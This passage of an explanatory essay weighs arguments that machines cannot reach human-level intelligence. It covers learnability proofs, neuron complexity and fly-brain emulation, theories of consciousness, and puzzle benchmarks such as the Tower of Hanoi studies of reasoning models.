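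A learner's bias can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose a row of switches controls a lamp, which lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a theorem about how badly networks do on puzzles like this when they learn by small adjustments to their weights. Changing a few weights brings no gradual improvement that could guide the network towards the rule. Yet a program that treats each example as an equation can learn the rule with school algebra, using only slightly more examples than there are switches.

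If a computer can do a task at all, some learner will succeed at it, if only because the answer is built in. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that an algorithm produces human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed this algorithm would therefore solve AI-by-Learning at once, given enough memory. Engineers cannot use this method because nobody knows the algorithm, but its existence means that human behaviour cannot be unlearnable for every possible learner. A proof that engineers will fail has to account for what might be built into their learners.

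Children are a less artificial example, since their helpful biases come from evolution. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and engineers may not find an equally good starting point.

### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks somebody might in principle prove that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, though he sees serious obstacles. The proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learners whose biases make that behaviour easier to learn.

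The proof might be repaired by finding one part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. For example, a patient person could use a secret key to work out a hash with pen and paper. But if the training data included her working, a machine could learn the steps one at a time, and it might already have seen a program for the same procedure. If the data left out both her working and her key, no machine could predict her answers, but neither could another person. A repaired proof would need a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn for some more interesting reason.

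Engineers might also try to avoid the problem by first working out how the mind works and then programming a machine to work the same way. Van Rooij and some of the same colleagues had already argued in 2021 that this would be intractable too. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes their imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who must explain a system's behaviour using data about what it does and how it works inside. They proved that no tractable method can do this in general. Guerzhoy's question seems to apply here too, since a method that cannot explain every possible system might still explain the human mind.

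Van Rooij and Guest have since restated the Ingenia theorem without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that "sooner will the sun die out" than anyone will create AGI through machine learning. In their draft, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. In the version published in June 2026, they weakened this slightly, writing that the systems cannot "realistically" do so in a way that is reliable across all domains.

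Guerzhoy has not proved that machines can learn to behave like people, and doesn't claim to have. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, but nobody has shown that it is the kind a feasible learner can exploit. Photographs and the everyday conversation of chatbots are evidence that real data can be much easier to learn than the worst case. Other parts of human thought may still be much harder, or engineers may never find the right bias for them.

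Van Rooij and colleagues also make a narrower argument, against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who makes this claim must prove that a tractable method exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But most engineers start work without a proof that they will succeed, and Krizhevsky's team didn't need one to train a network on ImageNet. The lack of a proof is a good reason to doubt that AGI is certain to arrive, but not a reason to think that it never will.

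## The argument from biology

The human brain is a working example of a learner with the right bias for human behaviour. Many sceptics doubt that a machine can match it, because living neurons do so much that artificial ones don't. Hardly anyone disputes the biology, but people disagree about which parts of it a machine would need, and whether it would need them to think well or only to feel anything.

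### What a real neuron does

An artificial neuron produces a number each time the network runs. A real neuron sends spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second, and their timing can matter as well as how many there are. An artificial neuron adds all its inputs together regardless of where they arrive, but a real neuron's response also depends on where signals from other cells reach its branches, called dendrites. Some of the channels on dendrites, called NMDA receptors, open fully only when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so signals that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other.

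Suppose signals A and B arrive on one branch of a neuron, and C and D on another. Each branch responds only if both its signals are active, and the cell fires if either branch responds, so it computes "(A and B) or (C and D)". A single artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot do this. Its four weights would have to add up to at least twice the threshold for it to fire for A with B and for C with D. They would also have to add up to less than twice the threshold for it to stay silent for A with C and for B with D. Three artificial neurons can do it, with one for each branch and one to combine them.

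In a 2021 paper in *Neuron*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate a whole cell. They started with a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and trained networks to predict when it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from the way dendrites combine signals. Human cells seem to be even harder to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), networks of equal size predicted a modelled human neuron less accurately than a modelled rat neuron at every depth tested.

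These results suggest that a faithful copy of a brain would need more computing power. One of the networks in the 2021 study had seven layers of 128 units, or nearly 900 artificial neurons for one real neuron. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed as many, a copy would take about 77 trillion artificial neurons. The true figure is probably lower, since most human neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. Even a 900-fold increase is less than ten doublings, and computing power has doubled far more often than that since the 1950s. The experiment also can't show that computers are unable to imitate neurons, because the neuron in the study was itself a computer program and the networks did imitate it.

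A cell's complexity also doesn't show how much useful work it does. A network might need many layers to predict how a crumpled sheet of paper will fall, but that doesn't mean the paper is doing useful computation. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a realistic model of a cortical neuron to sort patterns into two groups, the task for which the simplest artificial neuron was invented. The realistic model did about as well as the simple one. Where dendrites do help, engineers can copy the idea. Cortical neurons receive signals from the senses and feedback from other brain areas on separate parts of their dendrites. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, used this arrangement to train a multilayer network to recognise images.

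Neurons also affect one another through chemicals that spread well beyond a single synapse. Dopamine can change how strongly a whole group of cells responds, and nitric oxide passes straight through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Seth cites, argues that a silicon neuron would have to detect nitric oxide in an unmanageable number of places. The brain also keeps growing new synapses and losing old ones, whereas the developers of an artificial network usually fix its layout in advance, and training changes only the weights.

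### Energy and data

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Over twenty years that comes to

$$20\ \text{W}\times 24\times 365\times 20\ \text{hours}\approx 3{,}500\ \text{kWh}$$

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, took 30.84 million hours of computing on chips rated at 700 watts each. At full power, the chips would have used about 21.6 million kWh, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. That energy would run about 6,000 human brains for twenty years.

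This comparison leaves out that Meta had to train the model only once and any number of computers can run copies of it, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Using a trained model also takes much less energy than training it. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. So a person who spends ten minutes on a reply may use more energy than the machine would, although a model that works on a problem for hours uses far more than a single request does.

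Energy use matters a great deal to the claim that AI is mostly hype, because somebody has to pay for it, but it has little bearing on the claim that machines cannot match the brain. A machine that did everything a physicist does but used as much electricity as a small town would be a poor replacement for the physicist, yet it would still prove that machines can do physics.

The difference in data is larger. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. Children learn from more than words. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children born blind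 also learn to talk, so sight cannot explain the whole difference.

A common reply is that evolution did part of the brain's training by giving children the helpful biases they start with. The 3,500 kWh and 100 million words don't include the energy and data that evolution used. But the size of the genome limits how much this can explain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can take four values, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 800 gigabytes in their usual format, and the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a finished weight for every synapse, and must instead have passed on something much more compact, such as rough wiring plans and good rules for learning.

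Nobody fully knows what those rules are. Developers train artificial networks with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight contributed to it. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019) describes how trained networks sometimes develop internal patterns like those in the brain, but how a brain could carry out backpropagation was still an open question. The brain's rules may be much better than the engineers'. If so, engineers have better rules to discover, and today's models don't show how little data a later machine might need.

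### Learning on the job

A new employee is usually much more useful after six months than on the first day. A language model's weights normally stay the same after its release, so it doesn't improve in this way. It can read notes from earlier conversations, and developers can train it again, but neither is quite like the way a person gradually learns with practice.

Further training can make a neural network forget what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then trained it to add 2. It soon forgot how to add 1, because the new training changed weights that the old sums depended on. Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Neither method yet lets a machine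 learn steadily over anything like a lifetime.

The lack of continual learning is a strong point about the limits of current AI. It would support the claim that machines can never match the brain only if something prevented them from ever learning continually, and the biology gives no reason to think so. Some of the brain's methods are simple enough to simulate. Fruit flies learn to avoid a smell partly by weakening certain synapses when dopamine is present, and a computer model of a fly has now learned by the same rule.

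### How far brain emulation has come

That model comes from research on brain emulation. Emulation begins with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how researchers made the first complete connectome of a fly's brain. They stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The connectome was published in *Nature* in October 2024 and covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

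In the same month *Nature* published a working model of the fly's brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They used very simple neurons, which spike but have no dendrites. Each neuron's voltage, v, follows

$$\tau_m\frac{dv}{dt}=v_0-v+g$$

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and g is the effect of recent signals from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. The constant τₘ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds. An incoming spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every synapse it arrives through, or subtracts the same amount if the synapse is inhibitory. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

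Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same settings. They adjusted only synapse strength, choosing a value at which the taste of sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or mouthpart. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. That is impressive for a model that leaves out nearly everything described in the previous pages about real neurons, and it is more than anyone had managed with the roundworm's 302 neurons.

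Mammals are much further off. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. It also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched films. A whole human brain is over a million times larger than that sample. Correcting the map of a human brain would take about 20 million working years if each neuron needed as much work as in the fly, so the software will have to improve enormously. The field is also small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

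Shiu, a co-author of that report, also worked on the most widely publicised claim of 2026. In March, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had "uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Andregg claimed the fly's behaviour was 91 per cent accurate and said he believed it was conscious in a limited way.

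Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The team had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. A few neurons in the brain model controlled direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The fly's vision was "decorative", meaning that it had little effect on what the fly did, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones. The company also said it had not proved that a brain's structure is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

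Outside scientists objected to the word "uploaded". Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, said he would have expected a claim this big to come with a detailed account of the whole method. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that others asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

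In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington researchers linked a model of a roundworm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained the connecting networks until the fly walked. Roundworms have no legs, so the trained connections can produce convincing walking whatever brain they are attached to, and a video of a walking fly is poor evidence that its brain has been copied. The journal's reviewers agreed with the warning but noted that the researchers hadn't tried a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. A worm's brain also produces rhythms when it wriggles, which might have helped the fly walk.

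### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a test that did include a shuffled network, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map that covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, kept Shiu's settings and did not train the network. Twenty simulated flies looked for 32 sources of odour behind walls and reached 95 per cent of them on average. When the researchers shuffled the connections, so that every neuron had the same number of connections but different partners, the flies reached 18 per cent. When they replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, with its senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent.

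The result, which is still in preprint, shows that the particular wiring matters, but not that the wiring alone produced the behaviour. The researchers wrote the rule that turned the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network mainly supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was. In a smaller test with three odour sources, flies that had lost the mushroom body, a brain region involved in learning about smells, reached none of them. When the researchers set the number by hand, the same flies reached all three.

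Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven passed in full. In one that failed, the giant fibre, a neuron that makes a living fly leap away from danger, could not activate the next neuron in the pathway. In a real fly, the two are also joined by an electrical connection, which the map omits. When the researchers added one, the pathway worked. In the model, an odour also activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, and the cells then stayed active without any odour. As a result, the model learned to avoid a smell even when its "punishment" came without the smell. After the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, the model learned only when the smell and the punishment came together.

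Mineault lists other things that a connectome doesn't record, including the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each cell. It also doesn't record whether a fly is hungry, which changes how the fly responds to sugar. A connectome is therefore far from an emulation. But researchers can measure many of the missing facts, and the fly models partly work despite the gaps. This counts against the claim that a brain model must be complete to be useful, though following a smell is much simpler than writing a contract.

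### Life and consciousness

Even a perfect emulation might not satisfy critics who think that a mind has to be alive. Seth makes perhaps the most detailed case for this view, which he calls biological naturalism. As he uses the term, it means that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain perceives by predicting the signals it will receive and correcting its errors.
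2. Some of these signals come from inside the body. The brain predicts them in order to keep the body alive, and this regulation is the basis of moods and emotions.
3. The same effort to stay alive continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. What a brain does is therefore hard to separate from what it is made of.
4. So consciousness probably depends on life, and a computer running a program is not alive.

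For step 3, Seth cites evidence that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals. Such a spike helps maintain the cell as well as carrying a signal. Software isn't tied to its hardware in this way. A program gives the same answer on any suitable computer because the hardware spends energy keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Seth suggests that brains are too energy-efficient to work this way, so any computation they do may be inseparable from their cells.

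He connects the steps through the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. If s is a sensory signal and p(s) is the probability that the organism's model gives it, free energy F is a quantity that is never smaller than the signal's surprise:

$$F\ \ge\ -\ln p(s)$$

A body temperature of 37°C is expected for a person, while 41°C is very surprising. Sweating and moving into the shade make the expected temperature more likely and also keep the person alive. On this theory, perceiving the world and surviving in it are parts of one process.

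The right-hand side is the same formula as the loss in training a language model, with a signal in place of a token. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that the free energy principle, if correct, makes it more likely that language models are conscious. Seth can answer that an organism's predictions keep it alive, whereas a chatbot that predicts badly doesn't die. This difference is real, but the principle doesn't explain why it should determine whether a system feels anything. Seth also acknowledges that the principle's larger claims are disputed.

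The step from 3 to 4 is the least secure. Human feelings may well be tied to staying alive because of how humans evolved, but this need not be true of every possible conscious thing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, also objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. One of Seth's own examples supports this. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson configured electronic chips by trial and error modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits depended on exactly where their parts lay on the chip, and others on the temperature of the room. The chips' behaviour was tied to what they were made of, yet they weren't alive. *Only what is alive can be conscious* recounts a converse argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, that life is itself a kind of computation.

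Seth says his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether. He doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, so he would accept that an artificial system might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists reject step 4. They define a mental state by what it does, so they think things made of different materials could have the same mental state. For example, they define pain as the state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature try to escape whatever injured it and avoid it in future. If they are right, a silicon creature with such a state would be in pain.

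In 1995 David Chalmers defended a version of this view with the thought experiment that Pylyshyn had used against Searle, in which surgeons gradually replace a woman's neurons with perfectly matched chips and her behaviour stays the same. If silicon can't support consciousness, her experience must either vanish all at once or fade gradually. If it vanished all at once, replacing one neuron out of billions would have ended her entire mental life. If it faded, then halfway through she would see a faint pink while sincerely insisting that the tomato in front of her was bright red, although her reasoning was otherwise perfect. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that her experience would stay the same.

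The philosopher Ned Block replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. If consciousness depends on biology, her experience would change during the operations, and she might fail to notice, since people can be wrong about their own experience. Block's reply shows that this is possible, but it would still be strange. She would have to be wrong about nearly all of her experience for the rest of her life, with no fault in her reasoning that anyone could detect.

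Peter Godfrey-Smith and Cao object that a real neuron responds to nitric oxide, electric fields and its own energy supply as well as to spikes. A chip that ignored these would behave differently, and eventually the woman would too. Seth adds that imagining a perfect chip tells us little about the real world if nobody could make one. This is a good objection to treating the thought experiment as an engineering plan, but it is less effective against Chalmers's conclusion, because real neurons aren't perfectly consistent either. People lose brain cells, drink coffee and run fevers without ceasing to be conscious. A chip might only need to stay within the range of variation that a healthy brain tolerates, and nobody knows whether silicon could do that.

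### Whether a machine must be alive to be capable

Even if Seth is right and no computer will ever feel anything, a computer could still design bridges. An accurate enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligent by his definition, just as a simulated chess player actually plays chess.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger draws a stronger conclusion from similar premises, that true AGI, beyond mere mimicry, is extremely unlikely to come from present methods. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, he argues that organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while someone else gives an algorithm its goal. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are poorly defined and they have to work out what matters, whereas an algorithm works in a small world where every problem is already defined.

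Whether this limits performance depends on what "true" AGI means. If AGI must have goals of its own that come from staying alive, the definition rules out ordinary computers. If it only has to do the work that people do, goals that people give it may be enough. An accountant can prepare a tax return well without having chosen it or caring about the client's money. Jaeger's point about poorly defined problems is more serious, since much human work begins with a vague request. But it predicts that machines will do badly at such work, which employers can test.

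In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes the biological naturalists who think that computers lack some ability or complexity that consciousness requires. Seth also allows for such a link, noting that current AI is weak at some things that seem connected with consciousness in people, such as adapting quickly to new situations, judging the limits of one's own knowledge and learning from a few examples. If those abilities require consciousness, and consciousness requires life, then biology limits what a computer can do. Neither premise has much direct evidence, but the conclusion can be tested. Someone could invent a card game, explain it once to a machine and see how well it plays. If the machine played as well as a person, then either it would be conscious or the game wouldn't require consciousness, and in both cases being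 made of silicon wouldn't have stopped it from learning to play.

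## The argument that language models only recombine their training text

If a machine learned a new card game from one explanation, that would also be evidence against a simpler and more popular objection to AI, that language models only recombine text they have already seen. Bender, Marcus and LeCun have each argued something like this, but their claims lead to different predictions.

### What each critic predicts

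In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about which forms go together and without any reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

Whether this is true depends on what the model is said to recombine. If the pieces are phrases, the claim can be tested by asking a model to add two eight-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ such pairs, over 500 times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training data. A model that reliably gets these sums right can't have found most of the answers there, so it must have learned a way of adding. A critic could reply that the model is still recombining procedures it has learned, but a child doing long addition does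 the same. The point about meaning is harder to test with sums because, as with Bender and Koller's octopus, a right answer doesn't show that the system connects its words with anything. Evidence that a model keeps track of the situation a text describes, and uses this to choose its words, would count against the parrot description.

Marcus says neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on cases that don't. In an example he has used since the 1990s, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but it sees only even ones, such as 1010 and 0110, which all end in 0. Given 1111, a person would answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Because the last input was always 0, the weights attached to it never changed, while the network learned to always make the last output 0. Marcus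 concludes that a mind needs rules with variables, such as "whatever x is, answer x".

A network that succeeded far outside its training range, without help from a conventional program, would prove him wrong. But few people outside the AI companies know what a commercial model's training data contains, so a critic can nearly always suggest that a success was within the range. The clearest tests use small networks whose training data the researchers chose.

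LeCun argues that predicting text cannot lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a probability e of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If the chance of a mistake at each token, e, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one. Experiments can test each of these assumptions.

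LeCun's other main reason is that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and handling things. He wants machines to learn from video to predict events in abstract terms, for instance that a cup pushed off a table will fall, without predicting every pixel. He would be refuted if a model trained only on text could plan physical work as well as a person. A commercial model that did so would be weaker evidence against him, because he could attribute its success to its extra training on pictures and with rewards.

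### School problems with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh tested language models for memorised answers. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic questions, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions from it. A question about Sophie's 31 toy blocks might become one about Olivia's 47. The reasoning needed is the same, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on every version.

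Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. The best models' scores fell only slightly, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. This is some evidence of contamination, but a model that had only memorised the answers would have failed nearly all the new versions.

The researchers then added clauses that sounded relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent for o1-preview, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

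That looks like matching the form of a school problem, in which every number is usually needed. Children do this too. In 1979 researchers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 worked out an age from the numbers. The mistake shows poor reasoning in both cases, but people don't usually conclude from it that the children will never learn to reason.

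### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025 another team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which sceptics cited even more widely. The team gave models puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

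To move N disks, the player first moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves,

$$M(N)=2M(N-1)+1=2^N-1$$

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, although the method never changes.

The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 25 times on each size of puzzle. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning before answering, although they were well below their output limit. When the question included the solution method, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the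 same size.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He thought the results made it very unlikely that models like these would reach AGI. But he admitted that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and said that this was why we invented computers. His complaint is fair when applied to a product sold as a reliable problem-solver, but as a test of AGI it sets a standard that many people would not meet.

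Sudden collapse is also less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a player knows the method perfectly but slips on one move in a hundred, and never notices. LeCun's formula gives these chances of finishing without a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This player's results would collapse at about the same size as the models' did. The collapse therefore shows that the models couldn't reliably carry out the method, but it doesn't show that they lacked it.

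### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen said was written mostly by the model Claude Opus, made three objections. The first was that solutions for the largest towers were too long for the models to write out, whatever their ability. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also deliberately cut their answers short, and one wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

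In another of Apple's puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving those cases.

Finally, he asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Their success shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence of original reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

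Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit. Lawsen had conceded that most of the collapse came well below that limit. The models also failed to take three pairs across the river, which needs only 11 moves, although they could solve the five-disk tower, which needs 31. The researchers suggested that river crossings might be rarer on the web, which would fit Marcus's account, but they didn't have the training data to check.

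They also rejected the idea that DeepSeek-R1 failed because models choose each token partly at random, since it still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness. But a model that always picks the most likely token can still be wrong, so this test doesn't rule out simple mistakes.

As for programs, they said that letting a model use tools would reveal little about its reasoning, and cited Searle's Chinese room to show that someone can use a tool without understanding. That argument doesn't help them, because if it is sound, a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves without tools wouldn't understand the puzzle either.

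A Spanish team repeated the study later in 2025. The Decoder reported that the team confirmed that performance falls sharply on harder puzzles, but blamed many of the failures on the design of the tasks and the wording of the questions. When the team set only solvable crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But a boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because one pair can row back and forth, taking the others over a pair at a time.

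### Newer models on the same puzzles

By 2026 the point of collapse had shifted, but models still failed on harder puzzles. In April, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model passed the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but was the best at the logic problem SAT, which it solved up to the sixth level. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level.

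Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden fall suggests pattern matching. But their formula for the chance of success, which is the same as LeCun's, predicts a sudden fall for anyone who makes occasional slips. The unevenness is better evidence for their view, because a person who could do the hardest logic problems would probably also manage a medium-sized tower, given a pencil and enough patience.

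Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, looked at where the mistakes happen, using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty space. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They told the models the winning strategy, asked for one move at a time in separate requests, and took a vote among repeated answers. GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and in 96 per cent of attempts with 16.

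Nobody who understood the puzzle would find 15 impossible and 16 easy. The models failed because, at a few particular positions, they miscounted a long row of identical pieces and added or dropped one when they wrote out the new board. These positions differed between models, but each model made the same mistake nearly every time, so voting didn't help. This is a real weakness, but like miscounting the letters in "strawberry", it has more to do with copying symbols than with working out what to do.

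These results also count against LeCun's formula, because the errors were neither independent nor evenly spread. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models look eight moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of attempts. Apple had reported collapse at 24 moves. Each solution used about 43 million tokens, and people had supplied the strategy and the system for checking moves.

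*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had already solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by asking for one move at a time and voting on each move. A long task can therefore succeed even if each step has some chance of error, provided something catches the errors. Marcus could fairly say this supports him, since an ordinary program with explicit rules passed each position to the model and counted the votes.

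Small networks with known training data give a more direct test of his claim. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes networks that had an external memory and were trained on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. One design, Pythia, did not generalise to larger towers at all, as Marcus would predict. Another, Mamba, got at least 99.75 per cent of individual tokens right with 12 disks, but the number of whole puzzles it solved varied between training runs with different random starting weights. So some networks can go beyond the range of their training data, but this depends on the design and partly on chance.

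Unfamiliar games test commercial models in a similar way. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from 2026 failed at games whose rules they had to discover. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the important mirror effect but kept treating the game as if it might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. This fits the idea that models recombine old material when a situation calls for something new. The evidence covers only those two models, though, and later ones may do better.

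### Looking inside the models

Behavioural tests don't show whether a model got its answers by tracking the situation or by a shallower method. Researchers can check this by examining the network's internal activity and then changing it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), with a small network they trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", from millions of randomly played games, with no description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when the researchers left out of its training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

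They then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's activity which squares held which discs. The probe was right about 98 per cent of the time. But a probe might find information that the first network never uses, so the researchers altered that network's activity to make one disc appear flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had evidently formed something like a board and was using it to predict moves, which a system that only stitched together old move lists would not be expected to do.

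Such internal models can also be badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith worry about this kind of change, as in their example of a closed bridge, and the network did cope with it much worse than a taxi driver would.

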